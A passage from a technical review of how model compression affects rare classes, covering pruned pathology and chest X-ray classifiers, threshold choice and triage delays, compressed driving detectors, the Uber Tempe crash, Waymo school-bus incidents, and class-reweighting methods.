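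In *TAP-Path*, Hasan, Yeafi and Islam (2026) measured how well a compressed pathology model recognises rare cancers. They reduced Virchow2, a model for tissue slides, from 632 million parameters to 479 million by removing 8 of its 32 processing blocks and adding a new classifier. The compressed model also discards 30% of the image patches partway through. On a test covering 32 types of cancer, its accuracy was 87.98%, compared with 86.89% for the original. They also trained the last layers of one version to favour rare classes. That version had an overall accuracy of 87.13%, and its average recall on the rarest quarter of the cancers was 68.6%, compared with 70.0% for the original.

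The 1.4-point gap is smaller than the 2.2-point variation between training runs, so it doesn't prove a loss. It does show that average accuracy can improve without better performance on the rare cancers. The lowest score, an F1 of 0.174, was for rectal cancer, perhaps because it looks like colon cancer under a microscope. If so, the low score is due as much to the difficulty of telling the two apart as to rarity.

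### When a score becomes a decision

Average precision (AP) measures how well a network ranks patients, but a clinic acts on whether a score passes a threshold. If pruning lowers the scores for a rare disease without changing the ranking, as it did for rare attributes in the face classifiers of Iofinova and colleagues, a new threshold can restore the lost diagnoses. If pruning makes the ranking worse, as it did at high sparsity in the chest X-ray studies, a lower threshold can find those patients only by raising more false alarms.

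Eight-bit outputs can also erase differences between low scores. Only 0.17% of NIH-CXR-LT training images show a hernia, so a well-calibrated network gives most X-rays a hernia score close to zero. If the final score has only 256 possible values between 0 and 1, those values are about 0.004 apart, and scores of 0.002 and 0.005 both round to 0.004. The network can then no longer rank one of those patients above the other. Engineers can avoid this by computing the last operation in floating point.

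In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied thresholds on two chest X-ray collections, using only uncompressed ConvNeXt-Tiny models. VinDr-CXR has 1,500 test images, including 56 cases of its five rare findings. A version of MIMIC-CXR has 78,946 test images and 2,889 cases of 13 rare findings. For each finding, the usual threshold was the one with the best F1 on held-out images. F1 gives missed patients and false alarms equal weight, although doctors rarely want that.

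With ordinary training and these thresholds, the network missed 66.5% of rare findings on VinDr-CXR and 85.9% on MIMIC-CXR, averaged over the findings. Giving extra weight in training to rare findings, and to patient groups in which they are rarest, reduced the miss rate to 47.1% on VinDr-CXR but not on MIMIC-CXR, where it was 86.6%. Pham and colleagues then kept that network and changed only the thresholds for rare findings. The new rule picked the threshold that found the most cases in the worst-served patient group, as long as at least 5% of the alerts were correct. They also tried a minimum of 10%.

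| Collection and threshold | Rare findings missed | Rare-finding alerts per 100 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR, best F1 | 47.1% | 4.9 |
| VinDr-CXR, at least 10% correct | 31.3% | 18.2 |
| VinDr-CXR, at least 5% correct | 26.9% | 38.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR, best F1 | 86.6% | 6.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR, at least 10% correct | 81.1% | 7.1 |
| MIMIC-CXR, at least 5% correct | 74.1% | 19.3 |

On MIMIC-CXR, the 10% rule offers a better trade-off than the 5% rule. If the improvement were equal for every rare finding, moving from the F1 threshold to the 10% rule would find about 160 more cases and produce about 550 more alerts, or three to four per additional case. Moving from the 10% rule to the 5% rule would find another 200 cases but produce about 9,600 more alerts, or nearly 50 per additional case. Even with the 5% rule, the network would miss three-quarters of the rare findings. Its AP on them averaged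 only 0.067, and changing the threshold cannot improve such a poor ranking.

The misses are also spread unevenly across patient groups. On MIMIC-CXR, the ordinary network missed 85.9% of rare findings overall, but 94.9% in the worst-served age group and 96.0% in the worst-served racial group. Choosing the worst of several small groups exaggerates such gaps, because one will look bad by chance alone. In VinDr-CXR, many groups had five or fewer cases of a rare finding, and 69% of the test images had no record of the patient's age.

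The benefit varied by disease. On VinDr-CXR, the ordinary network missed 17 of 19 cases of calcification and 9 of 11 cases of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), while the final version missed 3 and 1. Detection of pneumothorax, the most urgent of the five diseases, barely improved. A hospital that compresses a model can easily reset its thresholds, but it needs enough examples of each rare disease to choose them, and those examples are scarce.

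### What a miss means for the patient

The harm from a missed finding depends on what the clinic does with a negative result. In triage, software puts urgent images at the front of the reading queue, so a missed finding delays the report. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated triage with data from a Hamburg hospital, covering about a million X-rays. Their software recognised eight findings. They used a separate network for pneumothorax because one of the training sets had only 11 cases of it. The table gives the time from X-ray to report in minutes.

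| Reading order | Average, pneumothorax | Longest, pneumothorax | Average, normal X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 |
| AI that misses 18% of pneumothoraces | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 |
| AI that misses 5%, with more false alarms | 36.7 | 1,293 | 101.8 |
| AI that misses 18%, with a maximum wait | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 |
| Perfect AI | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 |

Triage more than halved the average wait for a pneumothorax, but patients whose only finding the software missed waited with the normal X-rays, where the average wait rose by over half an hour. The longest wait also increased, to almost 20 hours. Lowering the threshold to miss fewer cases did not shorten the longest wait, because one patient among some 38,000 is enough to set it. A rule that moved any X-ray to the front after a set time cut the longest wait by about 200 minutes and added three minutes to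 the average. This rule also protects patients with a disease that the software was never trained to recognise.

Delays are longer in pathology. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* describes a test on 848 cases from NHS Wales, where routine biopsies at the slowest site had a median wait of 26 working days. Six of the 40 cancers were in the routine queue. In a simulation, the software flagged all 40, so those six patients would have moved to the front on the first day. Any cancer it missed would have stayed in the routine queue. Because the test included only 40 cancers, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%.

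When software acts as a second reader, a radiologist still looks at every image and can catch what the software misses, but a negative result may make the radiologist less careful. One study in the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* timed 11 radiologists over 18,680 chest X-rays. Software saved them 1.5 seconds per X-ray, and the saving came entirely from images the software had marked negative. Those images would include any with a rare finding that the software missed. Incorrect AI results also raised radiologists' false-positive rate in an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, cited in *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*.

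The risk is greatest in screening, or when software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, because a negative result may end the investigation. Negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, is a common safety measure for such systems, but it is misleading for rare diseases. In one emergency-department sample in the same review, 4 of 346 chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax and the software found 3. Its negative predictive value was 99.7%, but software that never flagged a pneumothorax would have scored 98.8%.

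*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest field test, a silent trial in which software read patients' X-rays but nobody acted on the results. Over 12 months at five NHS hospital sites, a commercial product classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal. Experts found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly subtle or overlapping lesions. That is 0.05% of all the X-rays, but about 1 in 400 of those classified as normal.

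Even with a pooled rate this low, the software could have performed poorly on a single rare disease. A disease with a frequency of one in 1,000 would have affected about 63 of the patients, and if the software had called half of them normal, those misses alone would account for the 0.05%. However, software of this kind only has to detect an abnormality, not name the disease, and this product was cautious, clearing only 35% of the normal X-rays.

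Radiologists also miss findings, so automated systems should be compared with current practice. ChestLink, a product that automatically reports normal X-rays, flagged 99.1% of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, while the original radiology reports had identified 72.3%, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. The gap was smaller for critical abnormalities, at 99.8% against 93.5%. Plesner and colleagues estimated that software could autonomously report more than 20% of a hospital's chest X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than current practice, according to the Radiological Society of North America, though Plesner wants a prospective trial before widespread use.

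Some of this software is already in routine use. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) describes a product that two English hospital trusts adopted in December 2022 and March 2023 to identify normal X-rays. Trials of finished products compare the software with radiologists, not with a larger version of the same network, so they can't show how much compression reduced accuracy. They could reveal a weakness on a rare disease if hospitals kept counting misses for each disease over several years. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, which examines the British case, calls for robust monitoring after products go on sale and notes that no framework yet determines who is accountable when the software makes an error.

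## Rare road users and unusual scenes in small driving models

Pruning a driving detector lowers AP far more for motorcycles and trains than for cars, and a detector built small from the start shows the same pattern to a lesser degree. Model size is only part of the problem, because full-size detectors also miss most strollers and children. No official report on the road failures described below attributes them to model size.

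### Removing filters from a street-scene detector

*Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Cygert and Czyżewski, 2021) was an early test of compression on driving detectors. It used Faster R-CNN, which proposes image regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. The main dataset was Cityscapes, 5,000 street images from 27 cities, mostly in Germany and mostly taken by day in good weather. Cygert and Czyżewski pruned either single weights or whole filters, raising the sparsity gradually during training. Removing whole filters saves time on ordinary hardware but lowers accuracy more than removing single weights. They averaged results over five networks for each setting.

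They then distorted the test images artificially. The weather group of distortions covers snow, fog, and changes in brightness and contrast.

| Filters removed | mAP, clean images | mAP, weather | mAP, blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.352 | 0.152 | 0.049 |
| 30% | 0.352 | 0.134 | 0.037 |
| 50% | 0.337 | 0.105 | 0.027 |
| 70% | 0.330 | 0.088 | 0.023 |

Pruning 30% of the filters does not lower mAP on clean images, but lowers it by 12% in simulated weather and 24% on blurred images. Pruning 70% lowers it by 6% on clean images and 42% in simulated weather. The unpruned detector already scored zero on noisy images, so pruning could not lower its score there.

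Much of this extra loss came from the training images. When Cygert and Czyżewski randomly altered the colours of the training images and added blur and noise, the unpruned detector reached an mAP of 0.258 in simulated weather, and the detector with 70% of its filters removed reached 0.221. Pruning therefore lowered mAP by 14% in simulated weather, close to the 12% drop on clean images. The altered training images already included changes in brightness and contrast, which made the test slightly easier. Noise remained the exception, as pruning lowered mAP from 0.194 to 0.103.

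The result was similar in real darkness. Cygert and Czyżewski trained detectors on daytime images from EuroCity Persons, which covers 31 European cities, and tested them by day and at night. Removing 70% of the filters cut mAP by 0.037 by day and 0.052 at night. With the altered training images, mAP fell by 0.038 both by day and at night.

### Which road users lose the most

The second half of the paper reports separate scores for each class on Cityscapes and on BDD100K, a set of American dashboard videos. The table compares the unpruned detector and the one with 70% of its filters removed, both trained on the altered images.

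| Class | AP on Cityscapes | Loss | AP on BDD100K | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.577 to 0.559 | 3% | 0.408 to 0.388 | 5% |
| Person | 0.390 to 0.362 | 7% | 0.318 to 0.266 | 16% |
| Bicycle | 0.329 to 0.314 | 5% | 0.221 to 0.163 | 26% |
| Rider | 0.404 to 0.394 | 2% | 0.256 to 0.193 | 25% |
| Motorcycle | 0.256 to 0.221 | 14% | 0.218 to 0.150 | 31% |
| Truck | 0.265 to 0.210 | 21% | 0.392 to 0.322 | 18% |
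| Bus | 0.495 to 0.432 | 13% | 0.417 to 0.339 | 19% |
| Train | 0.222 to 0.100 | 55% | 0 to 0 | none possible |
| Mean (mAP) | 0.367 to 0.324 | 12% | 0.279 to 0.228 | 18% |

This directly supports the claim that compression reduces performance more on rare classes than on common ones. Motorcycles lose 0.048 more than cars on BDD100K (0.068 − 0.020) and 0.017 more on Cityscapes. Their loss is also larger in percentage terms.

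On BDD100K, the first five rows of the table run from the most common class to the rarest, and the loss in points rises at every step, from 0.020 to 0.052, 0.058, 0.063 and 0.068. Trucks and buses don't fit this pattern, because both are more common in the dataset than bicycles but lost 0.070 and 0.078. Cygert and Czyżewski say rarity is only one of several causes, since some classes resemble others, are often partly hidden, or blend into the background. In one of their sample images, the pruned detector finds the clearly visible objects but misses a half-hidden motorcycle.

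Even light pruning can hurt a rare class disproportionately. With 30% of the filters removed, mAP on Cityscapes fell only from 0.367 to 0.360, but AP on trains fell from 0.222 to 0.186, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the drop in mAP. The pruning method also matters. A detector with 95% of its individual weights removed had about the same mAP as one with 70% of its filters removed (0.331 against 0.324), but its AP on trains was 0.160 instead of 0.100. The train figures are the least reliable in the study because there are few trains to test on. Weighting rarer classes more heavily in training recovered part of the loss.

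### A detector with a quarter of the parameters

The small YOLOv8 detector that Karjol and Hanna trained on BDD100K lost less accuracy than the pruned detectors, and its losses were more even across classes. Its overall mAP was 0.533, which is 10.4% lower than the 0.595 of the version with nearly four times as many parameters. AP fell by about the same percentage for pedestrians, and by two or three percentage points more for cyclists and motorcyclists.

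The overall mAP is a poor substitute for a common class's score, however, because it averages ten classes, several of them rare. Cars would be the natural comparison, but Karjol and Hanna give no separate figure for them. In the pruning results on the same dataset, cars lost 5% while the average lost 18%. If the small YOLOv8 also lost less on cars than on average, the real gap between common and rare road users is wider than these figures show. The cyclist and motorcyclist scores are also not independent, because BDD100K labels riders separately from their vehicles and both groups include the rider class.

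Karjol and Hanna write that a student of this size cannot match the large model on rare road users "regardless of training method", but they tried only two methods. The small detector fell just as far behind on pedestrians, who are common in BDD100K. Their results show that a smaller network finds fewer road users of every kind they scored, but provide little evidence about the effect of rarity.

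Differences in training are one likely reason that motorcycles lost 31% in one study and motorcyclists 12.5% in the other. Karjol and Hanna started both of their detectors from weights pretrained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that includes motorcycles and bicycles, and trained them for 50 epochs. Cygert and Czyżewski trained for 11 epochs on BDD100K and pruned during the first eight. Iofinova and colleagues found, using face photographs, that pruned networks need a long training schedule to recover.

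### Distillation and INT8 on the same detectors

Karjol and Hanna also trained a second copy of the small detector by distillation, with the large one as its teacher. The copy learned from the labelled boxes, at half the usual weight, and from the teacher's class scores and, to a small extent, its internal feature maps. They converted all three detectors to INT8 using 1,024 calibration images.

| Detector | mAP, 32-bit | Precision, 32-bit | Recall, 32-bit | mAP, INT8 | Precision, INT8 | Recall, INT8 |
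|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.595 | 0.718 | 0.554 | 0.456 | 0.546 | 0.416 |
| Small, ordinary training | 0.533 | 0.633 | 0.480 | 0.502 | 0.653 | 0.421 |
| Small, distilled | 0.532 | 0.716 | 0.483 | 0.502 | 0.748 | 0.423 |

Distillation made the small detector more precise but did not help it find more objects. At 32 bits, about 28 of every 100 boxes it reported were wrong, compared with 37 after ordinary training. AP was the same as after ordinary training for pedestrians and motorcyclists, and 0.003 lower for cyclists. The gain in precision disappeared when the labelled boxes had their full weight in training, so it depends on how much the small detector relies on the teacher. The gain also applies only at the threshold used for the table, since the two small detectors are level in mAP.

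The large detector lost 23% of its mAP when converted to INT8 and the small ones lost about 6%, which reversed their order. The small detectors were therefore better on hardware that only runs INT8. Karjol and Hanna attribute the large detector's loss to the wider spread of weights in large networks, which would make the rounding steps coarser, but they did not measure the spread. They converted networks that were already trained, and suggest that simulating the rounding during training might work better. They tested one conversion recipe on one family of detectors, using a desktop graphics card rather than a car's computer.

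The small detectors' recall fell from about 0.48 to 0.42, so they missed six more of every 100 objects, while their precision rose. Both changes are expected when rounding lowers the scores and fewer boxes pass the threshold.

The study reports per-class scores only for the 32-bit networks, not for INT8, so it cannot show whether those six extra misses fell evenly on cars and motorcycles. A carmaker that plans to run its detector at INT8 needs the per-class INT8 scores most.

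### Full-size detectors that miss strollers

A larger model does not solve the problem by itself. Many self-driving cars carry a lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to nearby surfaces and records them as a cloud of points. A 3D detector uses that cloud, often with camera images, to predict a box for each object, with a position, size and class. The usual tests of these detectors score only a few classes. The official test on nuScenes, a standard driving dataset, excludes strollers and groups children, police officers and construction workers into the pedestrian class, which consists mostly of ordinary adults.

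Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, retrained well-known detectors on all 18 nuScenes classes, the most common of which has 1,670 times as many labelled objects as the rarest. The lidar detector CenterPoint scored an AP of 82.4 out of 100 on cars and 81.2 on adults, but 0.1 on both children and strollers.

Ma, Peri and colleagues continued that work in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (2023) and have since added detectors published up to 2026. They call a class common if it has more than 50,000 labelled objects and rare if it has fewer than 5,000.

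| Detector | Sensors | mAP, common classes | mAP, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (2021) | Lidar | 76.4 | 3.5 |
| FSHNet (2025) | Lidar | 79.2 | 3.3 |
| CMT (2023) | Lidar and camera | 79.9 | 4.8 |
| CCF (2026) | Lidar and camera | 79.8 | 9.2 |
| Late fusion by Ma and colleagues | Lidar and camera | 80.7 | 29.2 |

CCF needs 10.2 gigabytes of memory to run, while CenterPoint needs 4.0. CCF scores less than six points higher on the rare classes and still performs poorly on them. Over five years, detectors improved on common classes but barely improved on rare ones.

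### Adding a camera to the lidar

Small objects return few laser points, and Peri and colleagues argue that even people struggle to recognise a stroller in a lidar scan. A lidar detector usually detects the object and locates it accurately but gives it the wrong class, while a camera detector recognises the stroller but misjudges its distance.

The first remedy kept only the lidar detections within a few metres of an object that the camera detector reported, which removed many confident false alarms. Changes to the lidar detector's training had already raised AP for strollers from 0.1 to 8.7, and the camera filter raised it to 31.6. For children, the training changes left AP at 0.1, and the filter raised it to 5.3.

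The later method of Ma and colleagues combines the two sets of detections in four steps:

1. Project each lidar box onto the camera image and match it with a camera box that overlaps it.
2. Drop camera boxes without a match, and multiply the scores of unmatched lidar boxes by 0.4.
3. Where a matched pair disagree on the class, take the camera's class and the lidar's position.
4. Where they agree, combine the two scores.

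The last step treats the sensors as independent witnesses. If $p(c)$ is how common class $c$ is, the combined probability is proportional to

$$\frac{p(c \mid \text{camera})\;p(c \mid \text{lidar})}{p(c)}$$

Suppose a class makes up 10% of objects and each sensor gives it a probability of 60%. The class scores 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.1 = 3.6 and everything else scores 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.18, so two moderately confident detections of a rare class combine to a probability of 3.6 / (3.6 + 0.18) = 95%. Ma and colleagues rescale the detector scores before combining them, since lidar detectors tend to be underconfident, and tune $p(c)$ on held-out data.

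Compared with the same lidar detector on its own, the fused system gained 3.6 points on common classes and 24.9 on rare ones, with AP reaching 45.4 for strollers and 32.1 for children. Part of the gain came from extra training data rather than from the camera input itself. Boxes on photographs are cheaper to label than boxes in 3D, so the camera detector could learn from more images, which alone added 6.6 points on the rare classes. Recognition was the main obstacle, since the rare classes reached 73.6 when Ma and colleagues replaced the camera detector with perfect hand-labelled boxes.

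The system still performs poorly at a distance. Its AP for children is 37.0 within 30 metres and 1.5 beyond that. It also needs more computing, which small models are meant to reduce. On a workstation graphics card, running both detectors at once took 360 milliseconds and 12.5 gigabytes of memory, while running them one after the other took 683 milliseconds and 8.5 gigabytes. A car at 60 miles per hour travels 18 metres in 683 milliseconds. Ma and colleagues note that nobody has optimised these systems for real-time use.

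Peri and colleagues think mistaking a child for an adult is much better than missing the child, and they designed a score that gives partial credit for such confusions. With that credit, the first camera filter's AP for children rises from 5.3 to 16.9. But the credit applies only when a box the detector labels "child" lands on an adult. A real child whom the detector labels "adult" still counts as missed, although this is the kind of error the score was meant to credit. Their confusion tables are better evidence, and they show that rare classes are most often mistaken for the dominant class of the same family, such as emergency vehicles for cars.

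Peri and colleagues themselves raise a further objection about strollers. An adult usually pushes the stroller, so detecting the adult might be enough to make the car stop, but not if the stroller has rolled away.

### Rare examples inside a common class

A fire engine with its ladder out is rare, but many datasets label it simply "vehicle", so a detector's overall score on vehicles can hide poor performance on rare types. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022), a Waymo study, tested a detector trained on every label in Waymo's public dataset. The detector's AP was 0.895 on all vehicles, 0.900 on those between 3 and 7 metres long, and 0.602 on those longer than 7 metres.

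This barely changes the class score because about 96% of the vehicles are of ordinary size. If a detector finds 95% of ordinary vehicles and 60% of large ones, and large ones are 2.6% of the total, overall recall is 94.1%. If compression halved recall on large vehicles to 30%, overall recall would still be 93.3%.

Methods that weight classes by their number of examples don't solve this problem either. They would give "vehicle" the lowest weight in training, so an overturned trailer would get the same low weight as a family car. A list of subclasses can't cover everything either. The rarest objects that Jiang and colleagues found in the data included a motorcycle underneath a trailer, a truck's loading ramp and some bounding boxes that human labellers had got wrong.

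A second model, trained on the detector's internal features for each object, estimated how probable those features were. Objects with improbable features counted as rare, so finding them did not require a list. Recall fell steadily as objects became rarer by this measure.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish rare objects from hard ones. A car 80 metres away behind a hedge is hard, because the sensors return too little information about it, and more examples would not help. A flatbed trailer in plain view is rare, and more examples should help. They tested this by training a detector on a tenth of the labelled data, then adding labels for 1,268 more objects, about 3% of what remained. They varied only how they chose those objects.

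| How they chose the extra objects | AP, ordinary vehicles | AP, large vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.881 | 0.355 |
| Hard: the detector had missed them or was unsure | 0.875 | 0.341 |
| Rare: improbable features | 0.888 | 0.483 |

Labelling hard examples was no better than labelling random ones, but labelling rare ones raised AP on large vehicles by 0.128 and also helped slightly on ordinary vehicles. AP on large vehicles reached 0.571 when distant objects and those with few laser points were also filtered out and a strong automatic labeller filled in the rest of the data. Doubling the number of extra objects raised this AP to that of the detector trained on all the labels, while using about 16% of the human labelling.

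Jiang and colleagues did not vary the size of the detector, so how much compression reduces performance on unusual members of a common class is still an open question for driving. A simple experiment would compare a detector with its compressed copy on vehicles sorted by rarity.

### How a wrong label reaches the brakes

AP scores detections in individual images, while a car acts on a sequence of them. After detection, a tracker links the boxes from successive images into one object with a speed and a direction. A prediction step estimates where the object is going, often using its class, since a bicycle in a lane will probably follow the lane. A planner then chooses the car's path and speed. Each step after detection can amplify an earlier error or compensate for it.

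The best-documented case is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Class given to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
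| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its class changed. Without that history, it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated any object classed as "other" as stationary. It never classed her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

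Uber's braking rules prevented the software from making up for its late recognition of the danger. The software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and had to build up to that gradually, so it needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 miles per hour. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction at that point would have left ample room. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when a little over 20 metres remained. It then waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms, and after that only began to slow gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

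Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The safety operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

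The NTSB's findings cover Uber's management of known limitations and its safety culture, the operator's distraction, and Arizona's weak oversight, but not model size or compression.

The crash still shows how a smaller model could do harm that AP would understate. If a detector checks an object ten times a second for five seconds and independently gives it the wrong one of two labels 10% of the time, the label will change about nine times. If compression raises the error rate to 20%, it will change about 16 times. Real errors cluster, so the true numbers would be lower, but software like Uber's would lose the object's history at every change. A tracker that keeps the history would be little affected. The same loss of accuracy can therefore be harmless in one car and dangerous in another, and testing the detector alone cannot show which.

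### Robotaxis and school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. School buses are rare in traffic, and those with the stop arm out are rarer. On 22 September 2025 somebody filmed a Waymo robotaxi passing a school bus as children got off, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, opened an inquiry on 17 October, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*.

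Texas officials counted at least 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing stopped school buses between the start of the school year and Waymo's recall in December 2025, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall updated the software on 3,067 vehicles, but the violations continued. One car passed a stopped bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, and the NTSB added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

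Only the January case has a published account of what the car did, in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

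The detector did not miss the bus in this case, because the car stopped and sent a query about whether the bus's signals were on. A person gave the wrong answer. The defect that led to the recall was similar. NHTSA describes cars that slow down or stop at first and then pass the bus, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Such behaviour could come from a vision model that stops detecting the signals, a planner that ends the wait too soon, or the instructions given to remote staff.

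On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update had worked and what was causing the violations. Reuters reported that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Waymo uses larger models to train the ones in its cars, so the smaller models may have lost some ability on rare vehicles. But neither agency has attributed the failures to model size or announced any cause yet.

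## Training and pruning methods that protect rare classes

Engineers can protect rare classes during training, by making their few examples count for more, or during compression, by considering those classes when choosing which weights to remove. The training corrections are simpler and better supported by evidence. In Cygert and Czyżewski's pruned street-scene detector, new class weights recovered about two-thirds of the average precision that the train class had lost through pruning. Researchers have tested most of the specialised pruning methods on faces, class-balanced photo datasets or patient groups, not on rare diseases or rare road users.

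### Showing rare images more often

Repeat-factor sampling shows images of rare classes several times in each pass through the data. If $f_c$ is the share of training images that contain class $c$, the class's repeat factor is

$$r_c = \max\left(1,\ \sqrt{t/f_c}\right)$$

The engineer chooses the cutoff $t$, and classes more common than $t$ keep a factor of 1. An image with several classes gets the highest factor among those classes.

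In the chest X-ray dataset NIH-CXR-LT, 88 of the 78,506 training images show pneumomediastinum, so $f_c$ is 0.0011. With a cutoff of 0.01, the repeat factor is 3.0, so each of those images appears three times per pass. Without the square root, the factor would be 8.9. "No Finding", the label on 57% of the images, keeps a factor of 1.

Common classes lose little accuracy, because training still includes all of their images. But repeating an image for its rare class also repeats the common objects in it. Showing a street photograph with one train and twenty cars three times instead of once adds two trains and forty cars, so the method corrects class imbalance in driving data less than its formula suggests.

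An engineer can instead discard images of the common classes. *Class–Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long-Tailed Learning* (2026) warns that resampling may duplicate some images or remove useful information. With a long tail, the loss of information is severe. Cutting "No Finding" down to 88 images would discard 99.8% of its examples.

### Making errors on rare classes count for more

The other basic correction leaves the images alone and multiplies the loss on each class by a weight $w_c$:

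$$L = -\sum_c w_c\, y_c \ln \hat{y}_c$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability the network gives class $c$. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69 with a weight of 1 and 6.9 with a weight of 10.

Inverse-frequency weighting divides by the number of images, so the 88 pneumomediastinum X-rays together count as much as the 44,625 with no finding. A milder version uses the square root, $\sqrt{t/f_c}$. A third rule divides by the "effective number" of images,

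$$E_c = \frac{1-\beta^{N_c}}{1-\beta}$$

where $N_c$ is the number of images in the class and $\beta$ is slightly below 1. The idea is that each new image of a common class adds less, because it resembles earlier ones. The first image counts as 1, the next as $\beta$, the next as $\beta^2$, and so on. With $\beta = 0.999$, the 1,000th image counts as 0.37 and no class can count for more than 1,000 images. The 88 X-rays then count as 84 and the 44,625 as 1,000.

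| Weighting rule | Weight of a pneumomediastinum X-ray compared with a "No Finding" one |
|---|---|
| Inverse frequency | 507 times |
| Effective number, β = 0.9999 | 113 times |
| Inverse square root of frequency | 23 times |
| Effective number, β = 0.999 | 12 times |

The largest weight is about 40 times the smallest, and theory doesn't determine which weight is right. Engineers usually tune the weighting rule on held-out images, but the NIH-CXR-LT validation set has 12,533 X-rays, and only about 14 of them would show pneumomediastinum if it were as common there as in the training set.

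Heavy loss weights on rare classes inflate a network's scores. If the network scores each finding separately and the loss weights a missed case 507 times as heavily as a false alarm, training pushes the score for a patient with a true risk of 0.2% up to about 50%. The scores can no longer be read as probabilities, and the network raises many false alarms at the default threshold, so the clinic has to choose a new one.

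Large loss weights can also make training erratic. Khalid and colleagues trained their chest X-ray networks on batches of 256 images, and only about one batch in four would contain a pneumomediastinum case. With a weight of 507, one such image would dominate the update for its batch, even if it were wrongly labelled. Repeating rare-class images instead spreads the same emphasis over more updates.

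Khalid and colleagues used neither correction, so it is unknown how much of the rare-disease loss they measured could have been prevented by class weights. Pham and colleagues found that, in uncompressed networks, giving extra weight to rare findings and under-represented patient groups reduced missed diagnoses on one of their two chest X-ray collections and had no effect on the other.

### Shifting the scores instead

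Logit adjustment corrects a classifier's scores for class frequency, often after training is over. The raw scores, or logits, become probabilities once the classifier normalises them. If $z_c$ is the score for class $c$ and $p_c$ is the class's share of the training data, the new score is

$$z'_c = z_c - \tau \ln p_c$$

with $\tau$ usually equal to 1. Suppose a common disease makes up 99% of the data and a rare one 1%, and an image scores 5 for the common disease and 2 for the rare one. The network gives the rare disease a probability of 4.7%. After the adjustment the scores are 5.0 and 6.6, and the rare disease has 83%. The image had raised the odds of the rare disease about fivefold from a very low starting point, and the adjustment removes the starting point.

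In a clinic where the rare disease actually affects 1% of patients, that starting point was informative. Of 100 patients with these scores, about 95 have the common disease, and the adjusted classifier misclassifies all of them. This can be worthwhile if the rare disease is dangerous and a second test is cheap.

In classifiers that score each finding separately, as most chest X-ray networks do, logit adjustment shifts every patient's score for a finding by the same amount. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold, and it leaves the ranking of patients and therefore the average precision (AP) unchanged. Logit adjustment can change which class is predicted only when the model must choose a single label. *Multiplicative Logit Adjustment Approximates Neural-Collapse-Aware Decision Boundary Adjustment* (2024) studies a variant that multiplies the scores to account for differences in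 how widely each class's features spread.

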